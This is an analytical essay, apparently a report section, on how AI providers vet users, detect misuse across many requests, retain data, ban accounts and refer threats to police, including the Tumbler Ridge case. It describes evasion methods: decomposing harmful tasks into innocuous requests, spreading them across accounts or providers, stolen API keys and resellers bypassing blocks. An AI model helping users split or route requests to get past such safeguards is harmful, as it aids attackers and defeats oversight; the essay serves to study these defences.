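OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to apply the same idea to biology. OpenAI offers trust-based access to GPT-Rosalind-6, and Anthropic's policy includes exemptions for trusted users. Vetting could be easier in biology than in cybersecurity, because many countries already certify laboratories that handle dangerous organisms and a provider could check those certificates.

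### Checking the answer against the user's clearance

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes granting access subject by subject. The provider and outside experts would first sort sensitive knowledge into categories by risk, then decide what a user must prove to access each category. The paper uses pathogen biology as an example.

| Risk | Example | Proof required |
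|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic knowledge | None |
| Moderate | Protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR | Identity check |
| High | Surface proteins of viruses | Biosafety certificate |

While the model writes an answer, a classifier identifies its category, and the system checks whether the user is cleared for it. If the user isn't, the system can refuse and tell them which proof is missing. When the classifier is unsure, the system can let the model continue but keep a fuller log and review the answer before the user sees it.

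Wybitul's scheme is meant to stop attackers who split a forbidden question into several that look harmless. The system refuses these questions by default, so an attacker needs credentials and can't rely on clever wording.

He argues that verification cannot leave legitimate users worse off if the provider asks for it only where it would otherwise refuse, because they can still accept the refusal instead of proving who they are. This holds only as long as the provider doesn't start refusing more requests. A provider that can offer vetted access has less reason to keep its public filter narrow.

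Blocking harmful requests that have been split into smaller questions inconveniences users, who must then verify themselves for answers they now get freely. Wybitul estimates the share of requests affected from a dataset of a million anonymised Claude conversations. He searched the conversation topics for keywords and found that 0.85% concerned pathogens, which he considers a tolerable upper limit. The same method put all of biology at 2.98%, so a rule that covered every question about pathogens would affect more than a quarter of biology conversations, although he expects a real system to be much more selective.

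Wybitul describes three ways to recognise the category. The provider could train separate models without the restricted knowledge, which would be hard to attack but might require dozens of versions. It could use classifiers like those that already filter answers. Or it could concentrate each category of knowledge in a small module inside the model and monitor when that module switches on. An attacker who kept the module off to avoid detection would also lose the knowledge in it. This last idea is entirely theoretical, and when he wrote, nobody had tested any of the three for sorting answers by risk. The paper is a conceptual proposal, and its title claims more than such a proposal can support.

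### A student, a freelance tester and a state laboratory

In Wybitul's example, an immunology student who asks which features of a virus's surface proteins antibodies recognise is asking for high-risk knowledge. The student would need a biosafety certificate, which someone who never works with dangerous organisms has no reason to hold, but could find the same answer in a textbook without one. Wybitul suggests manual approval for people who face structural barriers to certification, but staff would then have to spend time on a question any lecturer would answer. The scheme works for students only if the experts draw the high-risk categories much more narrowly than he does in his example.

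A freelance security tester can easily prove her identity, which Wybitul reckons costs less than $2 to check, but that doesn't prove that a network's owner has hired her to attack it. She needs permission that is tied to the job and expires when it ends. OpenAI acknowledged in May that wider access depends on knowing who the user is, what systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. It currently deals with the last two mainly through terms of use and monitoring. As an individual, the tester can get Blue, which hardly helps with the high-risk requests a penetration test may involve. She might set up a company and apply for Red, or work inside a client's approved account if OpenAI accepts her as an internal user.

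A state laboratory would probably pass vetting most easily, because it has trained staff, official premises and certificates from its own government. But if that government wants a weapon, its certificates are no evidence of peaceful intent. One user had Claude write a grant application on orthopoxviruses for a state-associated laboratory, which might well have had valid credentials. Blocking access by region is a cruder measure because it also shuts out civilian scientists, and in this case the customer got around the block through a reseller.

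Clearance is therefore most useful against people who have no credentials or who fear that investigators will trace them. These are largely the novices described in OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1. Clearance offers much less protection against the expert and well-funded teams described in the thresholds above those.

### When the wrong person gets access

Vetting also fails if an approved user lends out their access, loses it to a thief or abuses it. The risk grows with the number of accounts. If each of *n* accounts has an independent probability *p* of falling into the wrong hands within a year, then:

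**chance that at least one does = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n***

Suppose each account has a 0.1% chance of being stolen. The chance that at least one is stolen is about 5% with 50 accounts and over 99% with 5,000. These figures are invented and treat thefts as independent, though real thefts can affect many accounts at once. Still, the risk grows with the number of accounts, which is why a provider might accept thousands of users for moderately risky abilities but only a few dozen for the most dangerous.

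A physical security key lowers the risk from stolen passwords. It can't stop the owner from letting someone else use a logged-in session, or stop an intruder who already controls the owner's computer. Software that connects through an API key needs other protection, because thieves have often copied such keys. OpenAI requires GPT-6 Cyber requests to come from listed network addresses, so a copied key is useless elsewhere, but an intruder inside the customer's network could still use it.

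Insiders have already passed the checks, so the provider has to rely on limits and monitoring. OpenAI lets an organisation's administrators turn on Daybreak for particular employees or projects, and bans resale and use for outside customers. According to The Vanguard USA, GPT-6 Cyber also checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

Contractors and partners further increase the number of people with access. OpenAI lets approved security firms, including Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike, build its cyber models into their own products and services, which makes each partner's staff and systems a possible way in for attackers. Criminals were looking for this kind of opening when they stole keys from an AI vendor's testing environment and then tried to reach an unreleased Claude model.

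In spring 2026 there were reports that outsiders had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview while Anthropic was offering it only to selected organisations. How serious such a breach is depends on whose access the outsiders used, for how long and for what. Someone with a borrowed login can send requests but doesn't obtain the model's weights, and unauthorised users don't necessarily attack anyone. But even a short list of approved organisations can include a very large number of people and computers.

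Vetting can go wrong. On 10 August, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned stronger barriers against unauthorised users joining Daybreak. By 20 August, OpenAI had corrected a fault in its verification process, revoked the affected Blue accounts' access and told their owners to reapply. In its notice, OpenAI apologised for the disruption but did not say whether the fault had let in anyone who should have been rejected.

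### Who gets left out, and who decides

Vetting tends to favour large organisations. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 early participants in its April expansion. Eight are banks or investment companies, and most of the others are established technology and security firms. Such companies have staff who can complete an application and manage access. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software may have no employer to vouch for them and no money for a subscription and a security key.

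OpenAI has tried to address this objection by letting individuals apply for access and offering security teams $10 million in usage credits. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, told Gold that access should not be reserved for "the biggest fanciest companies". The later terms fit this aim poorly, since individuals cannot get access to the models that refuse the fewest requests.

A better reply is that people can benefit from a restricted model without using it. CNA reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classed all of them as high severity. The researchers also developed working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, and sent its maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches.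 Once the maintainers release the fixes, everyone who installs them is safer. But this doesn't help protect software that only one small company uses, because nobody with access to the model has a reason to examine it.

Foreign users face further obstacles. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and a certificate that is standard in one country may not exist in another. Wybitul proposes that providers work with regional authorities on equivalent certificates. This could help researchers in countries the provider serves, but not those in countries it excludes.

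The companies also decide who counts as trustworthy. OpenAI wrote in April that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised clear, objective criteria. Identity checks can be clear and objective. But OpenAI also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which requires judging how useful the applicant is and probably favours the well known. Its support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. In August OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals. By late November some applicants could try again, but OpenAI still didn't guarantee them a reason if they failed.

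Commercial interests can complicate these decisions too. The Decoder reports that Microsoft received OpenAI's most capable models for security work and in return committed its cybersecurity team to protecting OpenAI's models and infrastructure. This exchange may have good security reasons, and under OpenAI's terms a purchase alone can't guarantee access, but a smaller applicant has nothing comparable to offer.

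Gold quotes Baker as saying that OpenAI should not be the only judge of who gets access and would take guidance from the White House. Government involvement would make the decisions more accountable to American voters, but could make access depend more on an applicant's nationality or politics. Setting up independent bodies, as Shevlane suggests, would avoid some of this. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to official evaluators in the United States and Britain to test the model and its safeguards, but they had no role in admitting users.

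Vetting also reduces users' privacy by tying their legal identities to their questions, which Wybitul recognises as a surveillance risk. This could discourage a journalist who investigates spyware, for instance, from asking about it. Providers can reduce the risk by separating identity records from conversations and limiting who may connect them, but investigators need to connect them when an approved user turns out to be an attacker.

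These objections make a good case for published criteria, reasons for each refusal and an appeal to someone outside the company, none of which would require the provider to lower its security standards. They don't make a good case for giving GPT-6 Cyber to everyone or to nobody. The case for private gatekeeping would also weaken once advanced hacking abilities became widely available, because vetting would then mostly inconvenience the people who still applied. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a limited opportunity to strengthen protections before that happens.

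## How is misuse found when no single request looks harmful?

Vetting users and filtering out individual requests that look dangerous do little to stop someone with valid credentials who asks a series of ordinary questions. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example in August 2026. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Looking at these questions together might help OpenAI detect a cyberattack, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

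A provider can notice the connection only if it keeps some record of the first conversation until the second takes place. In 2026 this need brought AI companies into conflict with business customers whose contracts barred the provider from keeping any records.

### How a harmful project divides into harmless pieces

Most tasks in a large project are ordinary, so some people, such as the studio behind the deceptive dating apps, hardly need to disguise what they ask for. Others split their work on purpose, as the Yemeni missile cell did. AI agents can also split the work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

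Using several accounts hides the pattern further, because a provider that examines each account separately sees only part of the project. A stolen key instead mixes the thief's requests with the owner's, so the provider has to notice a change from the owner's usual behavior.

Misuse is hardest to detect when someone splits a project between providers. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that an attacker can give the difficult but harmless parts of a task to a strong, well-guarded model and the easy but harmful parts to a weaker model with fewer safeguards. The strong model's provider may then never receive a harmful request.

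When the pieces do reach one provider, it can add up weak evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives:

**odds that an account belongs to an attacker = starting odds × *r*^*n***

Here *n* is the number of suspicious requests, and *r* is how many times more often attackers send such requests than other users do. If one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker and *r* is 3, one suspicious request raises the probability that the account is an attacker's to about 0.03%, but ten raise it to about 86%.

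These figures are invented, and the formula assumes that the requests are independent evidence, which isn't true for people whose jobs involve all of them. If there are ten hired security testers for every attacker, and both groups send the same requests, a matching account has at most a one in eleven chance of belonging to an attacker. Reading more of the account's history won't change that, so the provider needs other information, such as whether the target's owner hired the tester.

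### From stored signals to an investigation

A provider that monitors accounts usually starts by deciding what data to keep. It can store whole conversations, or only traces such as classifier results, request times and network addresses. Traces reveal less about users, but they are less useful when investigators learn of a new type of attack. Investigators can search stored conversations for signs of the attack, while old classifier results cover only what the classifier was built to detect.

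The provider then looks for accounts that may be linked. Signs include shared payment details, devices or network addresses, and almost identical prompts. Any of these signs can mislead. Students at one university may share a network address, and a reseller's unrelated customers can look like a single heavy user.

Next, software combines the signals into a risk score and ranks the accounts. A language model can read the activity behind the highest scores and summarise it for an investigator, who looks for an innocent explanation before the company acts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that human reviewers still add value by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms.

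Providers publish few details of their own systems. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. The precaution is reasonable, but it makes the systems hard for outsiders to assess.

A provider may be unable to tell individual users apart when they reach the model through another company's app. Thousands of people can share the app builder's API key, and only the builder knows who sent what. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* therefore advises builders to have staff review flagged prompts and to restrict or remove users who often break the rules. If a builder doesn't do this, the provider can't easily do it instead.

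### How well does detection across requests work?

Most public measurements cover the easier task of finding an attack within a single conversation or a known sequence of requests. Even on this task, Google's Gemini probe missed attacks about three times as often when they emerged over several messages as when they were short, openly harmful requests.

In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2025) divided harmful tasks into steps that looked harmless, and these attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-4o. They then had a small, inexpensive model judge each new step together with all the earlier ones. This monitor stopped 93% of the attacks and remained effective when unrelated tasks were mixed in. However, it received every step in order, whereas a real provider must first work out which of its millions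 of requests belong together.

Summaries of overall use can help find misuse that no single request reveals, and they expose less of what individuals wrote. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in a 2024 paper, has a model summarise each conversation without identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. The system leaves out groups that are too small, so that analysts don't see a description of one person's unusual conversation. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules.

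The minimum group size also limits Clio as a safeguard. Clio suits large campaigns with many similar requests, but could overlook one person working patiently on a weapon. Investigators who want to stop a campaign must trace the grouped conversations back to particular accounts, which removes some of the privacy. A provider also can't summarise conversations it has already deleted.

### Zero data retention and Anthropic's June rule

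Zero data retention is a stronger promise than not training on a customer's prompts and answers, because a company could keep that data for years without training on it. Under zero data retention, the provider can still run automated checks while it handles a request, but it normally can't compare the request with earlier ones. The virologists' reseller took advantage of this limit.

By early April 2026, Anthropic had completed an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. From 9 June, under a new rule described in its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company would keep prompts and outputs for 30 days on Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5. The rule applied on every platform that offered these models, including other companies' cloud platforms. Nothing changed for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept, but organisations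 with zero data retention had to accept storage or do without the models.

Anthropic argued that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. An espionage or extortion campaign may be apparent only when requests are viewed over a longer period. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, the company called the rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". It also admitted that the rule could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow.

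OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) instead previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* adds that the automated systems discard the data after analysis and retain only narrowly defined signals about any abuse. OpenAI planned to publish a technical white paper in September. It began deploying the system that month, but by late November only a small group of companies could use it.

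In September, Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers, including large banks. Until the system was ready, eligible customers would get zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic was willing to serve some customers for weeks without the retention it had called essential in August. It may have considered those customers low-risk, but the exception suggests that commercial pressure also mattered.

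The public beta opened on 23 November. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers must still retain data from Mythos and Fable models for 30 days, but can keep it in their own cloud storage. Software run by the cloud service scans the data for signs of sophisticated attacks. The June rule still applies to organisations that had zero data retention and haven't qualified for an alternative.

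### Who holds the data, and who gets the alert?

| | Anthropic's 30-day retention (June) | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing (August) | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (September; beta in November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data sits | With Anthropic, or with Amazon or Google when customers use those companies' own services | On infrastructure the customer controls; OpenAI also planned an option to store it in encrypted form | In the customer's own cloud account |
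| Who holds the keys | The provider by default; eligible customers can add their own | The customer | The customer |
| Who runs detection | Automated systems that look for misuse on the provider's side | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic, or Amazon or Google on the services they manage |
| Who sees an alert | Anthropic, whose approved reviewers can read flagged conversations | The customer sees the full alert; OpenAI sees its category and severity | The customer sees the details; Anthropic gets an alert without the conversations |
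| Who can act on it | Anthropic | OpenAI can enforce its rules; the customer can investigate and appeal | The customer decides how to respond and reports back to Anthropic |

OpenAI requires customers who combine zero data retention with Private Safety Processing to set up storage that they control. The phrase "zero retention" is therefore easy to misunderstand, because the customer still keeps the conversations for a time. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, makes this point in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), arguing that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information.

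Anthropic's alerts are incident records that it calls Safety Cases. In safety engineering, the term usually means a structured argument about acceptable risk. Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that each record includes the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of flagged transcripts, which the customer's security team then reviews. However, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), the stored safety records are in a protected format that the customer's staff can't read directly. A customer may therefore need its own logs to find out what somebody asked the model to do.

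Customer-held keys mainly prevent the provider's staff from opening the stored files. The provider's software still has to read the conversations to detect misuse, so the customer must trust that it does only what the provider claims.

Engineers hope to replace some of this trust with technical proof. In confidential computing, a processor works on data inside an isolated area that the machine's operator can't normally inspect. Remote attestation lets the hardware prove to a customer which software is running there before the customer releases a key. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the OpenAI engineer who leads its work on such systems, argues that these tools can give stronger guarantees than a written policy. He also acknowledges unresolved difficulties with appeals, incidents and software updates, which change the program the customer has already checked.

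As of late November, OpenAI was also testing Private Inference in a closed alpha. Private Inference would hide prompts and answers from the company even while its model processes them. If the company can't see the content at any stage, misuse checks will have to run inside the protected environment too.

### When the customer is the wrongdoer

If a thief has copied a company's key, it makes sense to alert the company, which wants the attack to stop and can cancel the key. Alerting the company usually also helps when an employee is attacking outsiders, unless that employee is on the team that reads the alerts. But a front company, or a state laboratory working on a weapon, would learn from the alert that it had been detected, and could then change its methods or move to another provider.

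Under OpenAI's design, the company can still use the category and severity of an alert to decide whether to enforce its rules, and the customer can appeal by sharing the relevant conversations. For example, a security firm could show that a client had hired it. However, OpenAI has to make its first decision without reading any conversations, so it may cut off an innocent customer or let a guilty one continue for too long. A dishonest customer can also choose which conversations to share.

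Anthropic's newer design depends more on the customer's honesty because, Metz reports, the customer decides how to respond to an alert. Anthropic also receives the alert, so it could presumably question or suspend a customer that never resolves its cases. But its September announcement didn't explain what happens if a customer ignores an alert or wrongly reports it as harmless. Much of the protection therefore comes from deciding which organisations qualify. A major bank is unlikely to be a front for criminals, but the risk grows as more organisations qualify.

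Honest customers can also respond too slowly. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, a customer's security team now has to review the alerts. A company that reads its alerts only on weekdays could miss an entire campaign as short as the ShinyHunters affiliate's 34-hour theft of login tokens. Under the June rule, Anthropic's reviewers could examine the flagged conversations and act.

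Keeping each customer's data separate may also make it harder to link the parts of an attack that uses several customers' stolen keys, because each customer's storage holds only its own part. The provider can compare the alerts it receives, but it has nothing to compare if no part is suspicious enough to trigger an alert. Neither company explained in its announcement how its system would handle this case.

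### Privacy objections and the companies' answers

Many business customers accepted that monitoring was useful but objected to the provider's staff reading their data. Law firms hold privileged documents, banks hold information that could move markets, and drug companies handle confidential safety reports. Rules may limit who can see this material, and the firms already have trained staff with permission to review it. If Anthropic had also stored their data, the firms would have had to notify their own customers and change contracts.

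Under the June rule, Anthropic restricts who can read the conversations it retains. Staff can't read them by default, and only a small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. A tamper-proof log records each time a reviewer opens one. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. It also says that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission. These limits address the risk from careless or curious employees, but they don't help a customer whose own rules forbid any outside storage.

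Customer-controlled storage answers that objection better, but it has exceptions. OpenAI still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because US law requires it to report apparent cases. Exame reports that Anthropic's new system covers requests through its main programming interface but doesn't automatically cover uploaded files, the results of batch jobs or sessions with its managed agents.

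Ordinary users get none of this. OpenAI designed Private Safety Processing for eligible business and API customers and left its consumer settings unchanged. Anthropic also retains conversations on its consumer plans as before. Someone who discusses an illness or a divorce with a chatbot may have as much reason for secrecy as a bank, but lacks a bank's power to negotiate. The risk of misuse gives providers a reason to monitor consumer accounts, where they often know less about the user, but it doesn't explain why consumers couldn't have some of the same limits on who reads their conversations.

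There is little independent evidence for the companies' main claims. Anthropic claims that its new system gives customers "complete privacy" while being state of the art at preventing hostile use, but its September announcement included no miss rate or false alarm rate and did not show why 30 days is the right period. Help Net Security noted in September that Anthropic hadn't disclosed how much past activity the system examines at a time, which affects whether it can catch an attacker who works slowly. When OpenAI previewed its system in August, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* found few details about how it would work or handle false positives.

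Abdullahi reports that Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe evaluated Anthropic's system in private tests, and a security executive at Wells Fargo praised its division of responsibilities. These customers have strong reasons to care about where their data goes, so their approval is some evidence that the storage arrangements meet their needs. They are less able to judge whether the system catches a determined attacker, especially one who controls the customer's account.

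## What happens after a provider finds misuse?

When monitoring flags an account, someone has to check whether the alert is right. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company does this for threats of violence. Trained staff read the flagged conversation, the messages around it and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, send it for closer review or decide that the user broke the rules. If the offence calls for a ban, OpenAI tries to close the account immediately, may close the same person's other accounts, and looks for attempts to open new ones. A few cases go to a deeper investigation, which can end with a report to the police.

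### Warnings, bans and victims

OpenAI doesn't ban everyone who breaks its rules. According to OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report*, which covers the European Union in 2024, an automated system tracks each account's violations and warns the user that the account is at risk. Users who repeatedly break the rules can lose access to one service or to their whole account. Uploading child sexual abuse material even once can have the same result.

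In October 2026 OpenAI announced further steps short of a ban. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats with users who seem fixated on violence. OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats, and it plans to tell parents when it pauses a teenager's account for this reason. But the non-profit Common Sense Media found that month that ChatGPT's teen version often alerted parents late or not at all to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

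A cyberattack calls for more than closing an account, because the attacker may already be inside somebody's network. The owner of a stolen API key has to cancel it, and the organisations under attack need to know what the attacker took. Anthropic spent about ten days mapping the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Ten days is quick for an investigation that spans several countries, but too slow to stop a theft like the one Google described, which took under six hours. The provider can also use what it learns to improve its detectors, as Anthropic did with the technique that Amazon's researchers used on Fable 5.

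If a provider bans attackers immediately, they learn that they have been noticed, and the provider can no longer see what they do next. Investigators who wait may find more accounts and victims, but people can be harmed in the meantime. Waiting is therefore easier to justify for a propaganda campaign than for a break-in that is under way.

Providers publish little about how fast they act. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says the company reports median times in hours. The figure for a broad category is the median of its subcategories' medians, so a rare type of report that takes days counts as much as a common one that takes minutes.

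Outsiders who report a problem may get no response, if a small 2025 test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, is representative. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes the test, which concerned harmful answers, such as dangerous diet advice. It is therefore only weak evidence of how OpenAI treats reports about dangerous users.

### Appeals and wrongful bans

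OpenAI generally lets people appeal a ban, and a human reviews the appeal. In the EU, users can also take some disputes to an independent body outside the courts. But nobody outside the company can tell how many bans are wrong. Even the number of suspensions in OpenAI's EU data is hard to interpret, because the company counts warnings and suspensions together.

Social media offers a rough comparison. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 24,000 disputes brought to this independent body in a year. Where its reviewers could see the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time, and they overturned 52% of the decisions to remove something. The figures show that a company's own review can leave many errors uncorrected, but they aren't an error rate for all platform decisions, because people are more likely to bring a dispute when they have a good case.

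A ban from a chatbot is harder to review than a deleted post, because the evidence is a private conversation and a full explanation might reveal to an attacker how the detector works. If the provider also closes linked accounts after a mistaken ban, relatives or colleagues who share a device may lose their accounts too.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and 11-year-old stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Another 25 people were injured, according to WTOP's *Families of Canada school shooting victims sue OpenAI* (2026).

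Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* reported on 21 February 2026 that OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without alerting the police. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* that OpenAI contacted them after the attack.

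In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained how the company had handled the account (O'Leary, 2026). According to the letter, an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers considered both a ban and a referral to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not identify "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

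British Columbia disputes part of this account. In a lawsuit described in Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the province alleges that the reviewers did find a credible risk and recommended a referral, but that OpenAI's leaders declined. Edelson, the law firm that represents many of the families, writes in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the activity and that some wanted to contact the police. Both accounts come from OpenAI's opponents in court, and the company had not yet answered the province's complaint when Tom's Hardware reported on it.

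The ban did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT, because she had a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public. The families also allege that OpenAI told users in its ban notices how to regain access after 30 days, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Canada kiện OpenAI vì không báo cáo dấu hiệu vụ thảm sát*.

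O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible. Staff can now refer a user who hasn't mentioned a target, a method and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police and better detection of returning users.

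According to the letter, OpenAI had brought in experts to refine the criteria "several months ago", so the change may predate the shooting. If it did, OpenAI might have found the case by checking old bans against the new criteria, a step O'Leary doesn't mention. A referral still might not have prevented an attack that was months away.

In April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town for the failure to alert the police. Families then began suing the company in US federal court for wrongful death, negligence and product liability. Witnesses filed 30 more lawsuits around the start of September. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blames these suits on OpenAI's decision to leave mediation.

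On 21 September, the province announced its own suit, filed in California. It wants damages, changes to ChatGPT and the shooter's chat history. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that OpenAI had given the chats to the RCMP but refused to share them with the provincial government. The province also rejects the argument that privacy prevented a referral. OpenAI already held the user's name, email address and approximate location, and its privacy policy allowed it, but did not require it, to give personal data to the authorities to protect the public.

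### When should a provider tell the police?

Two considerations favour a lower threshold for reporting conversations to the police. The police may know things that a provider can't see from what a person types, such as earlier calls to the same address or guns in the house, so a conversation that looks ambiguous to a reviewer in California could alarm a local officer. People who plan an attack also don't have to describe the plan to a chatbot, so a provider that waits for a date and a target may miss them.

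The first argument against lowering the threshold for referrals is that the extra referrals contain fewer real threats than the ones the provider already makes. In a hypothetical example, a provider lowers its threshold and refers ten times as many users.

| | Referrals a year | Users who would have attacked | Referrals per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 200 | 10 | 20 |
| Low threshold | 2,000 | 14 | 143 |
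| Added by the change | 1,800 | 4 | 450 |

Under the low threshold, police investigate 143 people for each attacker. But lowering the threshold adds 450 investigations for each additional attacker, which is the better figure for deciding whether to lower it. For a planned school shooting, 450 investigations may well be worth it if officers begin by checking their records. This is less clear if each referral sends armed police to someone's door, or if the additional cases delay the most urgent ones.

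In a statement that Edelson quotes, OpenAI argued that frequent referrals could distress young people when officers turn up unannounced. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts might also stop discussing them with a chatbot, and so miss any encouragement to get help. The provider would then miss warning signs too. How often people stop for this reason is unknown.

*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a farmer in Brazil accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. They held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. The referral may have saved the boy's life. But the man's lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI supplied only his questions, not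 ChatGPT's answers. Including the chatbot's answers in referrals would help the police judge whether a user was planning a crime, inventing a story or following the chatbot's lead.

OpenAI cited the Brazilian case as evidence that its referrals disrupt violent plots. It made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but did not break them down by country or type of threat, or disclose how many led to arrests. Without data on outcomes, outsiders can't judge whether 200 is too many or too few. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including the breakdowns or arrest figures.

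Reports of child sexual abuse material, which US law requires, are far more common than referrals about violence. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the national clearinghouse in the first half of 2026. On a quarterly basis, that is roughly 300 reports for every referral about violence. Violent text is harder to judge than an image that is illegal in itself, because the text may belong to a novel.

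Police can also ask a provider for data. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* shows that in the second half of 2025 the company disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 requests for content, but only one of ten emergency requests. The low rate for emergency requests could mean that OpenAI is too strict or that most of the requests were weak. Emergency requests rose to 28 in the following six months. But police can only request data about people they already suspect, so these requests can't replace referrals.

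Who makes the decision also matters. Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, testified in November to a British inquiry into the 2024 murder of three girls in Southport. He said that experts in the company's legal team make the judgement calls, according to Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*. Lawyers know the privacy rules, but their job also includes protecting the company from liability.

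Brinsa (2026) writes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic has published no threshold for reporting conversations to police. He counts two conversations that the company reported within six weeks, one of which involved an alleged threat against its own chief executive. A company might well act faster to protect its own staff than to protect strangers, and a published standard would make such a difference easier to notice.

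The word "imminent" is the weakest part of OpenAI's standard for referring users to the police. Its April policy still requires an imminent and credible risk, yet the company would now refer a user who turned out to be eight months away from an attack. OpenAI must therefore be reading the word loosely, and dropping it for threats to kill several people would make the policy clearer. Someone with access to police records should review a credible threat of that kind even if the user mentions no date. For vaguer talk of violence, ending the chat or pausing the account does less harm than a referral if the provider is wrong.

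### Do bans prevent harm or move it?

A banned user can give up, open another account or switch to another model. If the harm is proportional to the help the user gets, then:

**share of harm prevented = 1 − (share of users who carry on elsewhere × share of the original help they get there)**

As a hypothetical example, if 80% of banned users carry on with another service that is 75% as useful to them, the bans prevent 40% of the harm. Nobody has good estimates of the real figures. A provider can count the banned users it catches coming back, but it can't tell those who quit from those who moved to a competitor.

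Some determined users carry on after a ban or a refusal. The Tumbler Ridge shooter had a second account, and when Claude blocked requests from the virologists' reseller, the reseller sent them to other models. OpenAI describes a user connected to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user had it edit status reports on the wider operations, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. OpenAI saw this evidence only because it had not banned the user immediately.

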